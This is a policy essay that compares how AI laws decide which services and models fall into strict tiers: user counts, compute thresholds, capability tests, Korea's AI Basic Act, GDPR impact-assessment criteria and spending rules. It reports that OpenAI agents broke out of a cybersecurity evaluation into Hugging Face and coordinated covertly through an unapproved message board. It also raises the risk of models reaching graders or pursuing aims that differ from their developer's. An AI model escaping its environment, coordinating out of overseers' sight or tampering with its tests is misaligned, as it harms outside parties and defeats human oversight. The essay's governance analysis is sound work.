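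Vermeulen and Lemoine expect OpenAI's risk assessment to cover how ChatGPT selects and cites its sources, because this affects which publishers people see. If ChatGPT cited local newspapers less often, each reader would lose very little, but some of the newspapers might lose enough visitors to close. A bad update to ChatGPT could also change the answers that many millions of people get on the same day, compared with a few thousand people for a small service.

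This is a good reason for some duties to depend on reach, especially duties concerning elections and the media. It is less persuasive for harms that do add up person by person, such as injuries from unsafe products. EU judges overturn a legislative choice of this kind only if it is "manifestly inappropriate", so Amazon's defeat in court shows that the EU may lawfully use a count of users, but it is much weaker evidence that counting users identifies the most dangerous services.

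A user count is also easier to apply than the alternatives. The Commission considered adding qualitative criteria, such as a platform's effect on society and the economy, but rejected them because case-by-case decisions would be slower, more expensive and less predictable. Amazon replied that there were few very large platforms, so the extra work would have been modest. The total of only 28 designations by August 2026 supports that argument. But qualitative criteria would have given companies with expensive lawyers more to dispute in each decision, and Zalando raised many objections to the user count alone.

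A user count also keeps up with the market better than a list of products. ChatGPT's search feature went from 11 million to 186 million EU users in about two years, and nobody had to amend the DSA to bring it into the top tier once the Commission had decided it was a search engine. The DSA also lets regulators ask a fast-growing service to report its numbers more often.

The last argument is that large services can afford the duties. When the Commission proposed the DSA, it argued that very large platforms can absorb the additional burden. Amazon complained that the Commission had underestimated the costs. The General Court didn't decide whether it had, but held that such a mistake wouldn't make the law invalid. The Commission's assumption is surely correct for Amazon or Google. But a forum with 200,000 users might well close if it had to pay for a yearly audit. That could be a good result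 in the case of service B, but not in the case of the 999 harmless services of the same size.

Audience is only a rough guide to wealth, though. Wikipedia is run by a non-profit, yet it has more EU users than TikTok, which reports 135.9 million. The DSA's recitals allow for this to some extent, because a provider's steps to reduce risk should be proportionate to its economic capacity. A revenue test like the one in California's SB 53 would measure that capacity directly, but not how many people a service could harm.

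## Capability and training compute as triggers

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, so it can apply before the model has any users. Waiting to count users could let a dangerous model do damage first. The EU, California and New York all have capability triggers that rely mainly on training compute.

### The EU's systemic-risk tier

The AI Act's top tier for general-purpose models covers those with "high-impact capabilities". Recital 111 defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 111*). The definition is relative, so a model that meets it one year could be unremarkable two years later. Providers in this tier must test their models, including through adversarial testing. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

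According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model enters the tier if technical evaluations such as benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A model also qualifies if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The 2026 amendment did not change the compute threshold, although Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust it when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

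A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets or will meet the threshold. The provider can include arguments to rebut the presumption, and the Commission decides whether they are sufficient (EY, 2025). Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, these arguments must be about the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). A company whose expensive training run produced a model no better than its rivals' old ones would have a good case. Having few customers presumably wouldn't help a company with an excellent model.

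A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can also enter the systemic-risk tier. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that some less advanced models may pose systemic risks through their reach, their scalability or the software that others build around them. The Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII to decide whether to designate such a model. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* begins with the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute. The other criteria include the kinds of input and output the model handles, its benchmark results and its level of autonomy.

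Annex XIII also includes two counts of users. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The number of registered end users also matters, but the annex sets no threshold for it. If 500 companies build apps on one model and together reach 100 million people, the model is far below the business threshold, and the Commission would have to rely on the number of end users. Neither count puts a model in the tier without a Commission decision.

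### Estimating a model's compute

A standard approximation gives the training compute of a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads. For each token, making a prediction takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

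Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. Doubling the parameters to 200 billion raises the compute to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and puts the model in the tier. With the same number of tokens, the model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach California's threshold of 10^26.

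The formula counts only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in many recent models is only some of them. It also covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Afterwards, developers usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Each token the model writes in an attempt takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six more. The 100-billion-parameter model would therefore cross the EU threshold after writing about 1.25 trillion tokens in these attempts.

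Both laws count compute used for more than pretraining. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, and SB 53 includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Under SB 53, if a developer builds a new model by training an old one further, the compute used to train the old one also counts, so splitting one long training run into several short ones doesn't reduce the total.

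### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train one. If its revenue is over $500 million, it is a large frontier developer and has further duties.

| Tier | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents; don't retaliate against whistleblowers |
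| Large frontier developer | All of these, and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks; send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, according to National Law Review. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each. The law largely lets companies decide what their frameworks contain. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

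The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from these, meaning trained on their outputs, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. As amended in 2026, it uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

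Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three laws. Some legislators elsewhere have tried to avoid using compute as a trigger. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that would cover any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

### The case for compute

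Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations on the law's definitions and should prefer ones that developers can apply before they start training, that are simple to use and that outsiders can verify. All three preferences favour training compute over a test of what the finished model can do.

A compute threshold also excludes small developers, because large training runs are expensive. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, which are round but realistic figures, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million, before salaries, data and failed experiments. A university laboratory or a company that adapts someone else's small model for dentists won't reach that threshold unintentionally.

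The same calculation gives about $14 million for 10^25 FLOP, which a well-funded startup can afford. This helps explain a dispute in October 2026 over a draft federal bill that sets its threshold at 10^25. The investor David Sacks, who attributes the draft to Anthropic, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks has a point that the bill would cover more companies over time, because chips get cheaper while the threshold stays the same. But "most" is surely too strong, since few software companies train large models at all.

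### Frontier models below the threshold

The case for using training compute as a trigger assumes that the most capable models are those trained with the most compute. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, published evidence against this assumption in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so he can see the records behind the figure.

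SB 53 counts reinforcement learning toward training compute. According to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that the company's figure includes it too. Under the statutory text, then, these Claude models are not frontier models. Anthropic could release each of them without the transparency report SB 53 requires for a new frontier model, though it may choose to publish one anyway.

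However, a company is a frontier developer under SB 53 if it has trained or begun to train even one model above the threshold, and Kaplan wrote "most", not "all". Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, were trained with more than 10^26 operations. If so, Anthropic's revenue, which is far above $500 million, makes it a large frontier developer, and it must still publish a framework.

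A competitor that trained only models like the smaller Claudes would have no frontier models, so it would not be a frontier developer and would have no obligations under SB 53, whatever its revenue. This would be true even if its best model were as capable as one from Anthropic. The law would therefore work less well for companies that build capable models without training a very large one.

The EU Act handles this better than SB 53. Its compute threshold is ten times lower, so a Claude model trained with, say, 6 × 10^25 FLOP is still well above it. Unlike SB 53, the Act also covers high-impact capabilities directly, in Article 51, so a provider whose model matches the most capable ones can't leave the tier merely by pointing to a low FLOP count.

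Kaplan's disclosure also weakens the claim that outsiders can verify compute. Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates, had put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times California's threshold. After the disclosure, Nesov thought several of them were probably below the threshold. A regulator could make a better estimate from the company's records and cloud bills, which a rival or a journalist couldn't see.

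The Department of Technology asked for public comments by 1 June 2026, six months before Anthropic released the figure, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Under the statute, the definition of a frontier model should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", but it now leaves out several models that were at the frontier.

### How a fixed threshold ages

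Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 3 × 10^25 FLOP a year from now.

| Years from now | Compute for the same capability | Above California's threshold? | Above the EU threshold? |
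|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 3 | 9.3 × 10^23 | No | No |

The training compute needed for the capability drops below California's threshold after less than five months and below the EU's after about 20 months. By the third year, a company could train the model for about $1.3 million at the chip prices above.

The table probably exaggerates how quickly a small company could do this. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large training runs more than small ones. In one of his invented examples, a method makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. As the compute needed for a capability shrinks, developers move towards smaller training runs, where such methods help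 least. Companies also keep many of their methods secret, so a sixfold gain at the frontier may take a while to reach anyone else.

Distillation can keep a dangerous model below a compute threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with a trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. This takes 1.8 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier model under California's SB 53, where the threshold is 10^26. The company then uses the model to generate 20 trillion tokens of text, which takes 4 × 10^25 operations at two per parameter per token. Training a new model with 200 billion parameters on that text takes another 2.4 × 10^25. Even if both steps count, the total of 6.4 × 10^25 is below the threshold, though the new model may have inherited much of what made the old one dangerous. SB 53 has no rule for distillation, though New York's original text did.

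Before legislators update the threshold, they have to decide what it is for. If a law is meant to catch models that can do a particular dangerous thing, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as efficiency improves, because models will need less compute to do it. A law meant to catch the most advanced models needs a threshold that follows the amount of compute leading developers use. That may well mean raising it, since Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big training run will use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations.

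The EU Act and SB 53 are both written for the most advanced models, as Sacks also wants. This keeps the number of regulated companies small, but a model worrying enough to regulate in 2026 would no longer be covered in 2028 just because better ones existed. The older model could still be good enough for somebody who wants help with a weapon.

### Testing capability directly

A law could test what models can do directly instead of using training compute as a proxy. Developers already run such tests for their own purposes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that some developers specify dangerous capabilities in advance and tie the test results to decisions about development or release. In a threat simulation, for example, novices attempt a simulated version of the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and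 some without. The testers measure how much more often the novices with the model succeed.

Testing whether novices succeed more often with a model than without it comes much closer to measuring the hazard than a FLOP count does, but the results are noisy. Suppose each group has 20 novices, and seven succeed with the model and three without it. Even if the model made no difference and a quarter of all novices would succeed anyway, the groups would differ by at least four successes about one time in five. A company whose model crossed a legal threshold would dispute the result on these grounds. Bigger groups would reduce the noise, but these tests are slow and expensive, and someone would have to repeat them for every important new model.

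Incomplete elicitation is a more serious problem. Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best, which Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) describes as improving the prompts, tools and software around the model. In early 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models, predicted that at the start of 2026 AI agents would solve 54% of a set of real software problems with little elicitation and 87% with the best available. If a law set its threshold at 70%, the tier would depend on how much elicitation the tester did.

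Developers have a reason not to test their models thoroughly. Even a diligent developer can't anticipate what users will build around a model after its release, and Recital 111 acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, though a high score is good evidence that it is capable.

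Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, observes that companies justify releasing models partly by showing that their risk is below some upper bound. Once a model gets nearly everything right, the benchmark no longer provides a bound, because it can't distinguish a model that has just mastered the test from one that could do far harder things. The evaluation organisation METR likewise reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

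The essay suggests measuring models on problems that nobody has solved. Stronger models would again have room to score higher, but the measure would make an awkward legal test, because nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is until someone solves it. It could also place a harmless model in the tier because the model is good at geometry.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR later investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and collaborated. Testers who measure a model's capabilities assume that it stays inside the test environment. A model that can get out might also reach the answers or the grading software, and then its score would no longer measure what the testers intended.

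Finally, developers mostly run these tests on their own models. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, warned that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role that governments, and companies in their commitments, expected them to play. California has started to address self-testing. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) mentions two newly signed laws, one on independent organisations that verify AI systems and one that creates a state registry of AI auditors. It also announces recommendations that would make independent testing mandatory during training, development and deployment. Independent testing would remove the developers' conflict of interest, but the testers would still need better tests.

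### Loss and safety benchmarks

Some researchers are looking for a measure between compute and capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and Kaplan's post is a reply. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, so lower is better. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements from more efficient methods, so a limit based on it wouldn't become outdated in the way the table above shows.

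Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, where models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how well they attack a network. Pachocki and Kaplan also have in mind limits that companies would adopt to pace their own work. A legal trigger would need more, starting with an agreed body of text that every developer uses to measure loss and none has used in training.

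The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, has proposed pairing capability triggers with safety benchmarks. A capability test can show that a model is able to write attack code, and a safety benchmark can measure how often it does so when asked. Two equally skilled models pose different risks if one refuses 99% of such requests and the other refuses 40%, but a law based on capability alone treats them the same.

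A safety benchmark is more useful for deciding what a provider in the tier must fix than for deciding who is in it. If a good score let a provider leave the tier, the provider would train its model to refuse the benchmark's questions, which is easier than making the model safe. A good score is also weak evidence of safety for a model whose parameters anyone can download, because users can train the refusals away. Capability is harder to remove, so it is a more stable trigger, and the safety score can then show whether the provider's precautions work.

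### Whether to use technical proxies at all

Wang and colleagues want lawmakers to use technical proxies sparingly, and much of the evidence here supports them. An applicant who loses a flat because of a biased tenant-screening tool suffers the same harm whether the underlying model was trained with 10^23 or 10^26 FLOP. A compute threshold wouldn't help the regulator decide what to check in that tool, and it might draw attention to a few famous laboratories and away from the thousands of ordinary systems that make decisions about people.

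Defenders of capability triggers can reply that some hazards exist before there is any use to regulate. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they had no customers, so a rule based on listed uses or number of users would not have covered them. The same is true of a model stolen from its developer's servers before release. In both cases, a legislator could know in advance only about the model and the company training it.

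The laws differ in how far they cover models before they go on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before market release. A model that a company never meant to sell could therefore stay outside the systemic-risk tier, however capable it was. SB 53 applies once a developer has started to train a frontier model, and large developers are expected to assess the risks of using their models internally.

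SB 53 still did not cover the Hugging Face attack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This was probably because of the kinds of incidents developers must report, rather than the law's trigger. Most of these incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and a break-in at a software platform need not involve any of these. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it.

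The two positions are closer than they look, because Wang and colleagues accept technical proxies for severe and plausible risks that rules about use can't practically cover. Attacks by AI agents are now more than plausible, and nobody will tell a regulator that they plan to use a model for an attack. By Wang and colleagues' test, a capability trigger for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI agents seems justified.

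Their objection is stronger against the EU's broader version. The Commission's examples of systemic risk include weapons and control problems, as well as harmful discrimination and disinformation at scale. How much discrimination a model causes depends mostly on who uses it to judge people, and the harm from disinformation depends on how many people see it. A model trained with little compute can cause both, and a provider can't learn much about either from the size of its training run.

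## Combining triggers in rules for frontier models

Each trigger, including a compute threshold, suits some hazards and not others. The table below applies one version of each trigger to five invented products. The use-case list is Annex III of the EU AI Act. The vulnerability trigger is whether children are likely to use a service, as in the UK's Online Safety Act. The reach trigger is the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million monthly users, and the capability trigger is the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The table leaves out other limits on what each law covers.

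| Product | Use-case list | Vulnerability trigger | Reach trigger | Capability trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model used only inside its developer | Miss: research and coding aren't listed uses | Miss: the users are adult employees | Miss: a few thousand users at most | Hit: training took more than 10^25 FLOP |
| Companion app with 200,000 mostly teenage users | Miss: companionship isn't a listed use | Hit: most users are under 18 | Miss: less than half a percent of the threshold | Miss: a small model is enough for conversation |
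| Small CV-ranking model | Hit: evaluating candidates is a listed use | Miss: the users are recruiters | Miss: applicants don't count as users | Miss: ranking CVs needs little compute |
| Open-weight model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP | Miss: a bare model has no declared use | Miss: the developer can't see who runs the copies | Miss: nobody counts the people who run the copies | Miss: just below the threshold |
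| General assistant with over 100 million users | Unclear: depends on how the provider advertises it | Hit: many children use such assistants | Hit: more than twice the threshold | Hit: its model usually exceeds the threshold |

The internal model, the companion app and the CV model each set off exactly one trigger, a different one in each case. A law with only one of these triggers would therefore miss at least two of the three products.

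None of the four triggers covers the open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites research on four ways to get frontier capabilities without crossing a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute for each answer. People who download the model can try these methods. Existing thresholds don't count the compute a model uses when it answers, so *Beyond Training* treats them only as a useful first screen. To cover the model, a law would need a lower threshold, a capability test or a regulator that can designate individual models, as the Commission can under Annex XIII. Any of these would have to work before release, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

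### A model that never leaves the company

A frontier model without customers can still harm outsiders, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises findings by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate test environment, communicated through an unapproved message board and coordinated over several days. The Decoder describes them as internal frontier agents. OpenAI was still evaluating them, so a duty that began at release would have come too late to protect Hugging Face.

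The number of agents also matters, but training compute is the same whether a developer runs one copy of a model or a thousand. A year before the break-in, Ball and Ramakrishnan asked in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) whether hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

They also give examples of internal risks that depend on more than a single model. A developer might use a powerful model to trade on financial markets, and the danger would depend partly on the company's other software and staff. The developer might combine a capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons with a weaker model that has it. Or a model whose aims differ from its developer's might help train its successors or oversee the company's security.

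The EU Act deals poorly with such cases. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. OpenAI's evaluation looks like a clear example. The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and a regulator could argue that the test entered the real world when the agents reached Hugging Face. But the Act expects real-world tests to follow a written plan, so the phrase probably doesn't cover an escape.

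The Act is better at covering ordinary systems that a company builds for itself. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system "for own use" for its intended purpose. A bank that writes its own software to score loan applicants therefore has a provider's duties, even if it never sells the software.

South Korea's law is less clear about the same bank. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports the lawyer Kang Ji-won's warning that a lender could deny having any duties by claiming that it provides loans, not AI. The lender might then not tell applicants that AI had assessed them, leaving them little chance to challenge the result. Kang wanted the government to rule out this reading of the law. A frontier developer that kept its best model to itself could try the same argument.

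One objection to regulating internal use is that developers might run fewer of the experiments that reveal dangers if each one needed paperwork. Legislators could exempt tests in isolated environments, but that would have exempted the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were supposed to be isolated.

A serious incident could also trigger an investigation, whatever tier the company is in. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log cases of agent misbehaviour and investigate the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers. Three researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days on the Hugging Face investigation, according to METR's account in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They depended on the company's cooperation. A legal duty would remove that dependence, but an incident trigger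 only works after someone has suffered harm, so it can't replace precautions.

### Separate tiers for separate duties

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has several triggers and attaches different duties to each. The table uses the translation and summary in Park (2026), *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act*.

| Trigger | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Use-case list | "High-impact" AI: used in a listed area and likely to affect life, safety or basic rights significantly | Risk management, explanations, user protection, human oversight, records |
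| Capability | At least 10^26 FLOP, state-of-the-art technology, and a risk of broad and significant harm | Assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life; monitor and respond to safety incidents; report to the minister |
| Reach or revenue, for companies based abroad | An average of at least 1 million Korean users, or revenue above either of two thresholds | Appoint a representative in Korea |

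The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (CSET English translation, 2025) lists ten areas for high-impact AI, including energy, medical devices, transport, school assessment, and judgements about individuals such as hiring and loan decisions. The government can add areas by decree.

The number of users matters only for the duty to appoint a representative. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide, puts the revenue thresholds at about $662 million in total or $6.6 million from AI services. A company the ministry has fined may also need a representative. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* names two companies the rule covers. A reach trigger is sensible here because the duty is light and officials need someone to contact when a foreign service has many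 Korean users.

Because the tiers are separate, the duties for high-impact AI would still apply to a hiring tool even if 10^26 FLOP became a poor measure of capability. The CV model in the first table would be in that tier if it significantly affects applicants. The general assistant's developer would need a representative in Korea if it had no office there.

The capability tier is narrow because a system must meet all three conditions. Older models can leave the tier without an amendment because a system must use state-of-the-art technology to qualify. However, a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP stays outside the tier, no matter how dangerous it is. Park reports that no Korean model had reached the threshold and that only a few American ones were thought to exceed it.

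None of the Act's tiers depends on vulnerability, so there is no special tier for services that many minors use. The companion app would still have to tell its teenage users that they were talking to AI, because transparency rules cover all generative AI. Companies with high-impact AI should "endeavor" to assess its effects on people's rights, and any such assessment must take vulnerable groups into account. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 21 July added support for these groups. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes a bill that would add children to the vulnerable groups and another that would add the management of workers to the high-impact list.

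The Korean system has hardly been tested. The ministry is generally holding off on investigations and fines for at least a year, except in serious cases such as deaths, and the largest administrative fine is about $20,000. A critic writing for IAPP calls the framework "largely an empty shell". Its division of duties may still be worth copying, because lawmakers can set the size of the fines separately.

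### Any two of several criteria

European data protection law combines triggers less rigidly. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must assess the impact of its plans before it processes personal data in a way likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The regulation gives three examples, including large-scale monitoring of public places, but doesn't limit the duty to them.

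Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017), written by Europe's data protection authorities, turned this standard into nine criteria. PANELFIT's *In what cases must I carry out a DPIA?* gives the full list:

1. Evaluation or scoring of people
2. Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
3. Systematic monitoring
4. Sensitive or highly personal data
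5. Large-scale processing
6. Matching or combining datasets
7. Data about vulnerable people
8. Innovative use of technology
9. Processing that prevents people from exercising a right or using a service or contract

As a guide, processing that meets two of the criteria usually requires an assessment. The European Data Protection Board's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) repeats the criteria and explains why vulnerability is one of them. A vulnerable person may find it hard to consent, object or exercise their rights because the organisation has so much more power.

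An "any two" rule would work badly with the four triggers in the first table, because it would catch only the general assistant. It works better with the nine criteria, because several of them describe the same kind of risk, so a product can meet two without a large audience. The CV model scores people and contributes to significant decisions about them, so it probably meets two. The companion app processes highly personal data about vulnerable people, so it also meets two.

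The drawback is that a long list of criteria makes it easy to meet two. Suppose each criterion applied to 20% of all data processing, independently of the others. An "any two" rule would then cover about 56% of processing, and an "any three" rule about 26%. Real criteria tend to occur together, so these figures aren't estimates of real coverage, but they show how much coverage depends on the number of criteria a legislator requires.

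Over-inclusion is tolerable here because the rule only requires an assessment. The Working Party recommends doing one whenever it is unclear whether the law requires it. The same rule would be a poor basis for a licence or a ban. It also wouldn't help much with the internal frontier model. The developer might need an assessment because the training data describes millions of people, but that assessment would mostly cover the use of their data, not whether the model might attack another company.

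### User numbers that decide who supervises

Regulation 2026/1744 assigns supervisors based on reach. Under the amended Article 75 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office is solely responsible for supervising AI systems that are, or are built into, a very large platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act. National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

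Suppose a company sells a CV-ranking tool to employers, and a professional network with 50 million EU users has built a similar tool into its website. Both tools are on the high-risk list, and their providers have the same duties. A national authority would supervise the company, but the AI Office would supervise the network if the Commission has designated it as a very large platform.

The AI Office also supervises AI systems built on their provider's own general-purpose model, regardless of their audience. Exceptions include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the justice system. A popular assistant such as ChatGPT could qualify under both rules, though it is still unclear how much of ChatGPT the Commission's designation covers.

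The AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to explain its system, and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company refuses to cooperate. A national authority that suspects a violation can ask the Office to step in, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

A mistake in choosing the supervisor does less damage than a mistake about duties. If a user count is slightly wrong, the wrong authority may supervise the hiring tool, but applicants keep the same protection on paper. Reach is also relevant to choosing a supervisor, since a platform used throughout the EU could otherwise face 27 different interpretations of the rules. But this arrangement does little for the companion app, which has almost no duties to supervise.

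### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would classify companies by how much they spend and impose duties on those above a threshold. In their sample text, a "covered frontier developer" is a company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer that figure only as an illustration, and they leave the duties open, from publishing information to something as strict as nuclear regulation.

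They compare AI developers with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so US law regulates many financial firms as firms. Drugs are different, because a maker rarely does anything that makes a medicine more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A frontier developer is more like a bank because it keeps changing its products and uses them internally.

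Rules that apply to the whole company could cover staff vetting, theft of research secrets and internal use of models. They would also avoid the question of what counts as a new model, because a developer would report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it had found, whether they came from a new model, an update or better software around an old one.

Training compute is hard to count. It can be unclear whether a developer should include failed experiments, a run that crashed and restarted from a saved copy, or all the computation a model performs for customers if it keeps learning while they use it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that developers could game compute thresholds if they were allowed to leave out repeated computation and abandoned branches of a project.

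Spending is also hard to count. A large technology company may use the same engineers and chips for its frontier model and for the software that selects its advertisements, so it would have to decide how much of their cost belongs to AI research that the law covers. Accountants are used to dividing shared costs, but they would need rules for doing it, and the company would have an interest in the result.

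One of the two objections Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss is that a developer could divide its spending among several companies to keep each below the threshold. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that any attempt to do this would be obvious. This is convincing, and SB 53 already adds affiliates' revenue together.

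The other objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, made by companies that spend much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading developers would still pose special risks and need their own rules. That is probably true, but it leaves the smaller companies unregulated, a problem for which Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. The open-weight model in the first table could come from such a company.

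The $1 billion threshold may also be too high to serve its purpose. If a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million in rented chips, a company could do six in a year for about $834 million and have $166 million left for everything else before it reached the threshold. That might be too little for a conventional laboratory, but perhaps enough for one that mostly copied other developers' methods.

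A spending trigger would cover a company that spends billions but is outside SB 53 because it has never trained a model above 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan also accept mixed triggers as a possible intermediate step. For example, a rule could require both a model above a compute threshold and a minimum level of spending. SB 53 is close to this, but it uses revenue instead of spending.

A later proposal, described in Lawfare, would create a self-regulatory organisation for AI, supervised by a government agency. Its rules would have the force of law and bind all frontier developers. The organisation might adapt its rules faster than a legislature could, but critics worry that the industry would control it. It would still need a definition of a frontier developer to decide who must join.

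### Matching duties to triggers

A trigger best justifies duties that address the part of the risk it measures. If a hiring tool is on a use-case list, that is a good reason to require tests for bias, because the listing is based on the decision the tool affects. If many users are children, it is reasonable to require the provider to set time limits or remove sexual content. A very large audience justifies audits of effects on elections and the media. High capability justifies protecting the model against theft, testing it for dangerous skills, and checking its internal use.

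Duties that don't match the risk are expensive and may not help anyone. For example, the maker of a small CV model has little reason to protect it against theft by a foreign government.

For some products, a law needs more than one kind of duty. A general assistant might need tests for dangerous skills because of its model, and gentler settings for teenagers because of its users. That doesn't mean teenagers' use should trigger the capability tests, or that the model's training compute should trigger age checks.

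### Presumption, designation and revision

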